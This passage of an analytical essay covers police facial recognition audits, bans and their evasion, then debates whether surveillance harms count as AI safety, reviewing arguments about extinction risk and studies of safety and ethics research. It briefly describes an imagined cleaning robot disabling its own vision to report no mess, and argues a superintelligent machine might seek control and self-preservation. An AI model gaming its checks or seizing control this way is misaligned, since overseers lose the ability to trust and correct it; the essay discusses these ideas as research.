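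| British proposals | Police and other public bodies | Use that is not proportionate and intelligence-led | Places where officers believe wanted people could be |

The Illinois law changed what companies do. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its automatic photo tagging, and in 2021 it shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. Facebook cited wider public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. The same law led to Clearview's settlement with the ACLU, which left Clearview with government agencies as its customers. As a result, people in Illinois got much less protection from the police than from shops.

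### Evidence on whether audits and bans work

Audits sometimes change practice quickly. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition cameras after academics found them significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. This doesn't necessarily mean the cameras misidentified Black people more often, since a system could also be unfair because it reliably finds wanted Black people and misses wanted white people. The force acted before the data protection regulator's own audit, so that audit did not prompt the pause.

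Essex stopped using its cameras because of a finding of bias, while the national council returned to a setting it knew to be biased. Stopping may have been easier for Essex because it gave up one method of finding wanted people in one county, whereas every force in the country uses the national search. Public attention can't explain the council's reversal, because the public didn't yet know about the bias. If the laboratory had published its draft findings in March 2024, the council would have had to defend its decision publicly.

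Bans also change practice, but officers find ways around them. In 2024 Douglas MacMillan of The Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the city's ban. None produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests had broken the ordinance, and the department faced no consequences from the city. In Austin, Texas, which passed its ban in 2020, officers received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring police department.

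Those counts include only searches that left a record, and officers who phone a colleague in the next town to ask for a search may leave none. If the counts are complete, the bans worked fairly well, because five searches in about five years is very few.

The ban in New Orleans had a more serious failure. The city banned facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022 to let police search for specific suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post found in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending live alerts to officers' phones for about two years, and that the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story came out. A city that bans its police from running a system also needs to decide whether they may receive results from a system someone else runs.

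British police have also been secretive about a banned tool. Big Brother Watch's *BBC News* (2025), a summary of BBC reporting, describes how the National Police Chiefs' Council advised forces not to disclose whether they had used one. Outsiders can't tell whether a ban is working if the police won't disclose whether they have used the banned tool.

A legal limit can target one dangerous step in how police use a technology. In 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit by agreeing that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or a photo line-up that came directly from one. Police can still run facial recognition searches. The city also agreed to review its cases since 2017 in which officers had used the technology to get an arrest warrant, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years. If Fargo had followed the same rule, detectives would have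 needed evidence besides a resemblance before they sought a warrant for Lipps.

### The case against a ban

Police argue that a ban would leave dangerous people free. In January 2025, a live facial recognition camera in south London flagged a registered sex offender who was walking with a six-year-old girl. Officers stopped him, and he was later jailed for breaking a court order that restricted his contact with children. Supporters of a ban have to accept that police would miss some cases like this one.

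Supporters of the EU's rules do too. The EU's exceptions would probably not have allowed the deployment, because the man was not a suspect in a listed serious crime when the camera scanned him and nobody had reported the girl missing.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking court orders or notification rules. The police see the other 79 stops as useful supervision. A critic could reply that these 79 people were obeying their conditions, and that officers found them by scanning everyone else at the carnival.

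Police also claim that the cameras reduce crime. The Metropolitan Police reported that during the Croydon pilot, overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21% lower. A comparison with the previous year can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes in policing or a general fall in crime. Comparing Croydon with similar areas without cameras would be a fairer test.

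In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared data from 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that police use of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, without larger racial gaps in arrests for violent crime. This is better evidence than Croydon's, but cities choose when to adopt the technology, and a department that buys it may also be improving its detective work in other ways.

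### Does better accuracy lead to wider use?

Critics who want a ban doubt that any limit will last. In their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued that faces differ from other identifiers because people can't easily hide or change them, the cameras are already in place, and governments and companies already hold the photographs. Adding recognition is therefore cheap, and each accepted use makes the next one easier to justify. On this view, repairing the technology makes matters worse because it removes one reason to refuse it.

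Virginia offers some support, because an accuracy standard there became the condition for lifting a near-ban. In 2021 the state barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's specific approval. The next year it replaced that restriction with a law allowing algorithms that find at least 98% of true matches in a federal test and perform similarly across demographic groups. The 98% requirement is incomplete because it doesn't measure false matches. The British database algorithm found 99% of true matches at a threshold of 0.80, but at that setting one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match.

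The British government has openly linked safeguards for facial recognition to expanding its use. Its consultation paper argued that existing law didn't give police the "confidence to use it at a significantly greater scale". The November 2026 announcement of new safeguards followed an £11 million investment to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. The announcement also described the replacement algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than a test on 401 people can support.

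Police may also become able to search the faces of most of the adult population, not only those of people they have arrested. The government has asked whether police should be able to search passport and driving licence photographs directly, instead of asking the Home Office to do it for them. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports that officials had concluded, without seeking the data protection regulator's advice, that using passport photographs this way was "not controversial".

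But the history of the national search suggests that police respond to usefulness more than to fairness. A 2021 upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches in Home Office tests but still produced more false positives for women than for men. Police ran over half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports more than 250,000 in 2024 alone. If the two counts cover the same searches, about half were run in 2024, so use grew after the software got better at finding people and before anyone had fixed the bias.

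Poor results haven't reliably slowed expansion either. Liang reported that London was expanding live recognition despite the rail trial's lack of matches. If police expand the technology whether or not it works well, refusing to repair it would expose people to more errors without preventing the use of more cameras.

The critics' objection is also weaker against some repairs than others. Raising the threshold on the existing search requires no new photographs or cameras, and it gives officers fewer people to investigate. The council could order a higher threshold again immediately and keep it until the new algorithm arrives.

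## Judging whether these harms belong to AI safety

Police can raise a threshold, and Parliament can restrict a camera, without deciding whether these are AI safety issues. The label matters mainly because it attracts money, staff and political attention. According to Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Britain announced an AI Safety Institute and the United States launched a safety consortium on the same day in November 2023. People who study AI's harms disagree about whether surveillance should count as an AI safety issue.

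Some argue that present harms are safety failures and should be central to the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) argues that safety research should start from real incidents and consider who has power over a system. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that reserving the word "safety" for human extinction implies that biased policing isn't a safety matter for the people it affects.

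Others want safety research to stay focused on catastrophe, because a catastrophe would be irreversible and too few people are working to prevent one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination, though he added that discrimination needs urgent attention. The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the focus on catastrophe in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024). He doesn't ask anyone to stop studying present harms, and he found that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. He counts himself on the safety side, but says he had expected the complaints to be more evenly balanced.

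A third group thinks critics of surveillance should refuse to call these harms safety issues, because the label turns political questions into technical ones. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, makes this argument. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and distrust the safety movement itself.

### What counts as an accident

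Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave one of the field's best-known definitions of an accident, which happens when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". They list five research problems and illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase to finish faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. It might also do something dangerous while learning, do badly in a place unlike the one where it trained, or need more human checking than people can provide.

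Several errors described earlier fit this list. Face recognition software that was trained on few faces from a group, and then confuses people in that group, has much the same problem as a robot in an unfamiliar building. Rotterdam wanted to find fraud but trained its model to predict what past investigators had recorded, so the model had the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues nevertheless set privacy, fairness and policy aside as separate subjects, though they said they strongly supported work on them.

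Raji and Dobbe applied the framework to real cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. News reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crossing. Federal investigators found that the car's human operator had been looking at a phone, and that managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did. They attributed the crash to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In another case, a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million on an IBM system. Privacy law kept the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead, and no doctor trusted it enough to use it on a patient.

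Those are still failures nobody wanted. Raji and Dobbe's Netflix example is different, because the company exposed subscribers' viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations, and the subscribers sued. They use the case to criticize the assumption of "benevolent designer intent", since people who control a system may knowingly accept harm to others. In the case of Shaun Thompson's stop, researchers using Amodei and colleagues' definition would ask why the software confused two brothers. Raji and Dobbe would also ask why officers kept demanding fingerprints, and whether Thompson had any real way to object.

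Raji and Dobbe look for more causes and more victims than Amodei and colleagues do, but both papers explain failures. Surveillance that works as intended is therefore not an accident on either account. The Xinjiang police app, for example, apparently did what its owners wanted when it sent officers to ask about a household's electricity use.

AI safety would have to include deliberate harm to count the app as a safety problem, and some researchers who worry about catastrophe already include it. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks by whose actions cause them, whether those people act together, and whether they intend harm. A rule that excluded surveillance because it is deliberate would also exclude a terrorist's use of AI to design a pathogen, and few safety researchers would accept that.

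### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Many AI ethicists say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already doing. The argument needs three premises:

1. Attention and money for AI's harms come from a limited pool.
2. Warnings about extinction take a growing share of it.
3. What they take would otherwise have gone to present harms.

Häggström shows why the first premise matters. Suppose funders give 20 units of money to work on catastrophe and 80 to work on present harms, then raise the catastrophe budget to 50. If the total stays at 100, the present-harms budget falls by 30. If the new interest raises the total to 140, the present-harms budget grows by 10. Work on present harms gains money only if the total grows by more than the catastrophe budget does.

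Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in a single style. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely the harms were, and how much they would matter.

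The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi registered, because with that many, some would look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
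| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about extinction made people care less about present harms, the last six changes should be negative. Only one is, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The third study's result for impact is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a large distraction effect unlikely. However, the second and third studies' impact results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The second study included British participants and had each person rate one randomly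 chosen immediate harm instead of all of them, which may explain some of the difference.

Safety supporters have sometimes read too much into these experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

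The experiments can't show what happens to funding or law. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but money a foundation spends on one problem isn't available for the other, and a minister may get time in Parliament for only one AI bill. Newspapers also have limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about police cameras. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing doesn't measure the effect of that replacement. The second study also measured support for AI policies, but the article's main text doesn't report the results. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

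The evidence about institutions is limited. Häggström cites a review that found AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after two open letters about extreme risks, but he notes that other causes could explain the rise. The release of ChatGPT, for example, probably increased interest in every kind of AI harm. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, so at least some legislators were aware of that danger.

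In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) judge the argument that concern about extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported. They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is a single case, and one of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want a company to remove bias from its training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that effort wasted. A better test would compare foundations that began funding work on catastrophe with similar foundations that didn't, looking at their later grants for work on present harms.

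Even campaigners on extreme risks may have a reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction. However, surveillance wasn't among those examples, and the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilize the public.

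### The case for concentrating on catastrophe

The argument for keeping safety research focused on catastrophe has four premises:

1. AI could kill everyone or permanently wreck civilisation.
2. People could not recover from that or learn from the mistake.
3. Too few people are working to prevent it.
4. Treating present harms as safety problems would weaken that work.

Häggström defends the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it probably did not find the best possible mind. Engineers should therefore be able to build machines far better than people at whatever it takes to seize control, and he thinks they may do so soon. He was relying on models like GPT-4 in June 2024, and today's much more capable models make this claim about timing easier to defend. Finally, he argues that such a machine might pursue goals that conflict with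 human welfare unless its makers prevent it.

The last step is the weakest. It assumes that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Häggström accepts that nobody has strictly proved the conclusion. The two assumptions explain how a dangerous machine could exist, but not how often training would produce one. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, but that figure is an opinion rather than a measurement. Even a much smaller chance would matter, though, because a one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

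The second premise describes a real difference between superintelligence and most surveillance harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to handle a superintelligent machine, whereas Robert Williams's arrest led to a settlement that changed police rules in Detroit. Some surveillance harms are permanent too. Nobody can give Angela Lipps back her months in jail or retrieve every copy of the MegaFace photographs. But a society can still change its laws after such harms.

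Researchers who study present harms also try to act before damage is done. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that warnings about biased machine learning came early enough to reduce the harm. This is plausible, though the essay doesn't compare places that heeded the warnings with places that ignored them.

Häggström cites the lack of a convincing plan for making superintelligent machines safe as evidence that the problem is neglected. The lack of a plan shows only that the problem is unsolved, which could be true even if thousands of people were working on it. The fourth premise is weaker still, because it is the distraction argument in reverse. Someone who thinks warnings about extinction needn't take resources from work on discrimination can't simply assume that work on discrimination would take resources from preventing extinction.

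The severity argument is therefore a good reason to fund work on catastrophe, but it doesn't show that surveillance belongs outside AI safety. Nuclear accidents are more severe than radiation burns in hospitals, yet both are safety problems.

### Harms that build up

Surveillance might also contribute to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk from "accumulative" risk. A decisive risk is one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, that ends or cripples civilisation. Accumulative risk builds as many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would survive causes a permanent collapse.

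Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has taught people to censor themselves. Cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars. She also describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, people resist, and governments respond with even more surveillance.

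Surveillance plays a fairly small part in this scenario. The power cuts start the collapse, and most of it would make sense without cameras. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it can show that such a path is conceivable but not how likely it is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), had similarly argued that present AI can worsen other existential risks, and left estimates of likelihood to later work.

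Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations fell without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that spread everywhere. But most of the world's economies and institutions survived Covid-19, so it is better evidence that a crisis can spread than that it can cause a collapse without recovery.

Harms accumulate when they happen faster than people repair them. Suppose a country's institutions can take 100 units of damage before they fail, and AI does five units a year. If courts, elections and regulators repair five units a year, the institutions never fail. If they repair four, the institutions fail after a century, and if they repair nothing, after 20 years. In the cases from earlier sections, Amsterdam shut down its welfare model and Detroit accepted an enforceable limit on arrests, but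 the US government withdrew two policies that had restricted surveillance. Nobody has measured whether damage outpaces repair in any country, and Kasirzadeh's proposed monitoring would need to do so.

### Could surveillance make a tyranny permanent?

Surveillance could contribute to existential risk more directly by helping dictators stay in power. Besides extinction, Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh quotes, includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of life's potential for a desirable future, and the philosopher Toby Ord includes dystopias from which nobody could recover. Dictators usually need many people to watch the population and enforce orders, and those people can refuse. If software could find organisers before they gathered a following and do much of the work of informers and clerks, a regime could survive with fewer loyal staff and face fewer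 successful revolts.

Part of this is already happening on a small scale. Moscow, for example, has used its metro-fare system against protesters. Using language models to read everyone's messages would add many false alarms, but that may not deter a government willing to detain innocent people.

Making a regime last longer is much easier than making it permanent. A dictatorship with a 5% chance of falling each year has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If surveillance cuts the yearly chance to 1%, the chance of lasting a century rises to 37%, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is still only about one in 23,000. A permanent tyranny needs a yearly risk very close to zero. Surveillance at home does nothing to stop foreign armies, and not much to prevent a failing economy or a fight over who succeeds the leader. East Germany's government had the Stasi and still collapsed within months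 once the Soviet Union wouldn't send troops to save it. A regime that controlled the whole world, or a few regimes that agreed to leave each other alone, would face fewer of these dangers.

It is quite plausible that surveillance can prolong tyranny, but the stronger claim that it could make tyranny permanent remains speculative. Even a century of tyranny would be a terrible harm to hundreds of millions of people. Researchers who care only about catastrophe therefore have a reason to study surveillance that works as intended. For them, the false alert rate of London's cameras would be a minor issue, and more accurate cameras could increase the danger. They would care more about who can order a search, whether a court can stop it, and whether the system could easily be used against political opponents.

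### The case for refusing the label

Chen worries about what happens to political demands once officials describe them as safety. His argument comes down to three premises:

1. Officials who accept a problem as one of safety respond with standards, audits and reporting rules.
2. These measures leave alone the constant collection of data and the weakening of workers' power that make AI profitable.
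3. Campaigners who accept the label lose the means to challenge those things.

He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety and security" against white mobs, and defined that right as freedom from lawless violence. Murakawa argues that this definition legitimized lawful violence and led reformers to modernize the police, and the prison population later grew enormously. This is one historical case, and the growth of American prisons had many other causes.

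British policy is consistent with the second premise, since the government's plan for police facial recognition pairs bias tests with more cameras. But that plan grew out of a debate about policing, so officials can reduce a political question to a technical one without using the term "AI safety". The European Union's AI Act is a counterexample to the first premise, because it sorts systems by risk and still bans some kinds of surveillance. Safety laws in other fields also include bans, such as those on asbestos in many countries.

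Critics who refuse the AI safety label and stay out of safety institutes leave the agenda to others. Chen accepts that AI should be safe and that people who audit systems are making it safer. He also agrees with Raji and Dobbe that power matters. They differ largely on tactics, because Raji and Dobbe hope to change what safety researchers study, while Chen expects the safety researchers to change the critics instead.

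### Where the safety movement came from

Gebru and Torres object to the people and ideas behind the label "AI safety". They invented the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes their argument. They trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as capable as people across most tasks, to Anglo-American eugenics. They say that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those pursuing AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

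The history is relevant to whether we should trust someone with power, but it can't show whether AI is dangerous. A chemist with vile politics can still be right that a factory is leaking poison. The claim about evading accountability is easier to check, for example by looking at whether the companies that talk most about safety also resist outside audits and legal liability.

Häggström concedes that Torres has a point about the industry, since the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement about extinction risk and kept racing to build more powerful systems. But he calls some of Gebru and Torres's methods deceptive, and complains that they quoted Hinton's comparison of extinction with discrimination but cut the part about confronting discrimination urgently. He also speculates that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups find it hard to take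 seriously a threat that would kill everyone alike. This speculation has the same weakness as the argument from eugenics, since explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it's false.

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres prefer in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that researchers build well-scoped systems for particular tasks. That might reduce the dangers of general-purpose AI, but it would do little about surveillance. London's cameras only compare faces with a watchlist, and this narrow purpose makes them better at it.

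Häggström wants the two camps to unite, and borrows his reason from the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that companies don't know how to control their AI, so neither people who want less racist chatbots nor people who fear being killed by machines can get what they want. The argument is convincing when a language model judges people by their dialect against its developer's wishes. It doesn't apply to ICE's face-scanning app, which its owners control well enough and use on people who aren't allowed to decline.

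In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the more modest proposal that the two fields work on problems they share, such as poor transparency and weak governance, without first agreeing on philosophy. Access for outside auditors is a good candidate, because someone testing a police algorithm for bias and someone testing a new model for dangerous abilities both need access that the owner can't simply refuse.

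### Facts, values and a word

Bristow and colleagues think one of the main differences between the camps is how likely each considers uncontrollable AI. That is a question of fact, although a very hard one. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI that nobody can control? | Fact | Tests of how increasingly capable systems behave, though only in part |
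| Does money for preventing catastrophe reduce money for present harms? | Fact | Funders' grants before and after they took up the subject |
| Does the safety label lead officials to choose audits over bans? | Fact | A comparison of similar laws with and without it |
| Should people wronged today come before a small reduction in the risk of extinction? | Value | Moral argument |
| Is an accurate, intended face scan a "safety" harm? | Word | An agreed definition |

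The fourth question isn't factual, because two people could agree on the facts and still answer it differently. For example, a funder might have to choose between a proposal that would prevent 100 wrongful arrests this year and one that would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million, which among eight billion people is an expected saving of 80 lives. Someone who wants to do the most good in total would probably pick the second. Someone who gives priority to disadvantaged people, or thinks a state has a special duty not to jail the innocent, might pick the first.

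The traditional meaning of "safety" doesn't favour either side of this debate. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare current usage with safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that AI researchers have stretched the term to cover both systemic injustice and speculative existential risks. Calling existential risk a stretch is a little odd, since human extinction is about as serious as a harm to health can be. Still, an engineer assessing a nuclear plant can work from well-understood ways it could fail, and nobody has a similar understanding of how superintelligence could fail.

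Some of the disagreement over whether these harms belong to AI safety is only about the word "safety", and that kind of disagreement usually ends when people describe the same case without the word. Almost everyone agrees that police shouldn't have jailed Lipps, whether or not they call her arrest a safety failure. But even without the word, people would still disagree about which harms a government's AI safety institute should spend its budget on.

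## How researchers, laboratories and governments draw the boundary

Conference reviewers have to decide which papers to accept, AI companies which abilities to test for, and ministries what a public institute should study, all without an agreed definition of AI safety. These decisions leave records, including the published papers, which three teams of researchers have analysed.

### Sorting 69,290 papers

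*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) made the largest count of papers to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro collected the main papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and used the 69,290 with usable abstracts. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three cover AI ethics.

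A language model sorted the papers in two stages, using only titles and abstracts. In the first stage it put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, the reliability of ordinary models, or everything else. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because a paper dropped in this stage could not be recovered later. It kept 8,374 papers.

In the second stage, a related model screened those papers again with longer instructions. It removed the ones in which ethics or safety was only a minor topic, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each remaining paper, it recorded the main subject, the kind of evidence, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and how the abstract dealt with race.

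| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all accepted papers, 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers, 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them just as an attribute in a dataset. None named Black communities.

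Safety research grew much faster than ethics research, but ethics research grew too, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. This is only weak evidence against the claim that safety work takes resources from work on present harms, because nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety research had not grown so fast.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different company repeat both stages on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, and on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people 85% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those results score 0.89 and 0.70. Agreement was lowest, at 0.46, on whether ethics or safety was more than a side note. One of the authors then judged 131 disagreements and agreed with the study's label in 96 of them. That review couldn't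 catch papers that both models had mislabeled in the same way.

### How the definition shapes the result

The models seem to have applied the definitions fairly well, so the results depend mostly on the definitions. Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it governs what the leading AI developers do. They classed papers on social bias in language models as ethics research unless the papers treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models.

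Under that rule, a paper showing that a chatbot is biased against people who write in African American English would usually count as ethics. Few papers about race could therefore end up in the safety class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this part of the result is "partly true by construction", and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the class label. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on the label, because the rule puts most of the relevant papers outside the safety class.

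The figures for harm to people have a similar problem. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper warning that AI could kill everyone could be among the 89% counted as mentioning none. Ethics research was defined as research on harms to people and groups. The gap between 11% and 78% shows that safety abstracts rarely name people whom AI is harming now, but not that safety researchers are unconcerned about people.

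The other two measures, vocabulary and venue, are more reliable. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others examined safety researchers' own tools, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English, but presented the problem as one of ethics. Race-focused papers made up about 8% of everything the three ethics conferences published, 0.6% at the language conferences and 0.06% at the machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears.

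Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts are consistent with that, but also with a division of labour in which people who study race submit to conferences whose reviewers know the subject. Counting how often safety abstracts name women, children or disabled people would help separate the two explanations. If the abstracts name no group at all, safety researchers aren't singling out Black people.

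Surveillance hardly appears on either side. Only 27 of the 4,226 ethics papers, which span six years, had surveillance and policing as their main subject. This undercounts relevant work because each paper was assigned only one main subject. A test of face recognition could have been classed under unequal performance, or a study of a welfare score under fairness in allocating benefits. Even so, 27 is very few compared with the roughly 14,000 surveillance papers that Acharya and colleagues counted in computer vision alone over five years, though they searched a much wider range of publications. Much of the best evidence about surveillance systems has come from journalists, campaign groups and government laboratories, whose work these conferences don't usually publish.

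Research on catastrophic risks was also scarce. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. The count leaves out preprints and company reports, where laboratories publish much of their work on extreme risks. But at these conferences, there was too little research on extinction to have crowded out research on bias.

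### Two studies with different pictures

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped 3,550 papers and, based on that map, proposed that the fields of AI ethics and AI safety work on shared problems. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from a list of laboratories and individual researchers.

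The researchers listed 60 risks discussed in ethics papers and 56 discussed in safety papers. One of them then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three risks from the combined lists. Many ethics papers received labels from the safety list. The two fields shared seven kinds of risk, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor information about training data and malicious use.

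Some of this overlap is superficial. Both fields want AI systems to be explainable, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations that help an affected person contest a decision, while safety researchers want to understand a model well enough to stop it failing. A Rotterdam claimant who wanted to know why the city had chosen her for a fraud check would learn little from a diagram of a model's internal circuits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers almost never use participatory methods, in which affected people help shape the research. "Facial recognition" was among the terms that appeared almost only in ethics papers.

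They did find that the wording of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers, but they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Another possible cause is that both fields now write mostly about language models, which would make their vocabularies more similar even if their concerns still differed.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences, which they selected using keywords and a language model. They report that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

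The overall figure of 83.1% is higher than the figure for either camp, probably because a link between the camps counts once in the overall figure but counts against each camp in the separate ones. Calculating the overall figure from the two separate ones on that assumption gives exactly 83.1%. The same calculation shows that about half the links would have stayed inside one camp if authors had chosen partners at random, so the separation is real and large.

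The same arithmetic suggests that the calculation put every author in either the safety camp or the ethics camp, even though just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had both safety and ethics keywords in their records. These authors are the most likely to connect the fields, and the calculation seems to have either left them out or assigned them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller's other main claim, that the two fields are connected mainly through a few people, is much weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Well-connected people lie on most of the shortest paths in almost any co-author network, so the result is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

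| | Silva and Oduro | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they compared | The main focus of each paper | The risks and remedies each paper discusses | Who writes papers with whom |
| How they chose safety papers | A narrow definition | An earlier review, laboratories and individual authors | Broad keywords, then a language model |
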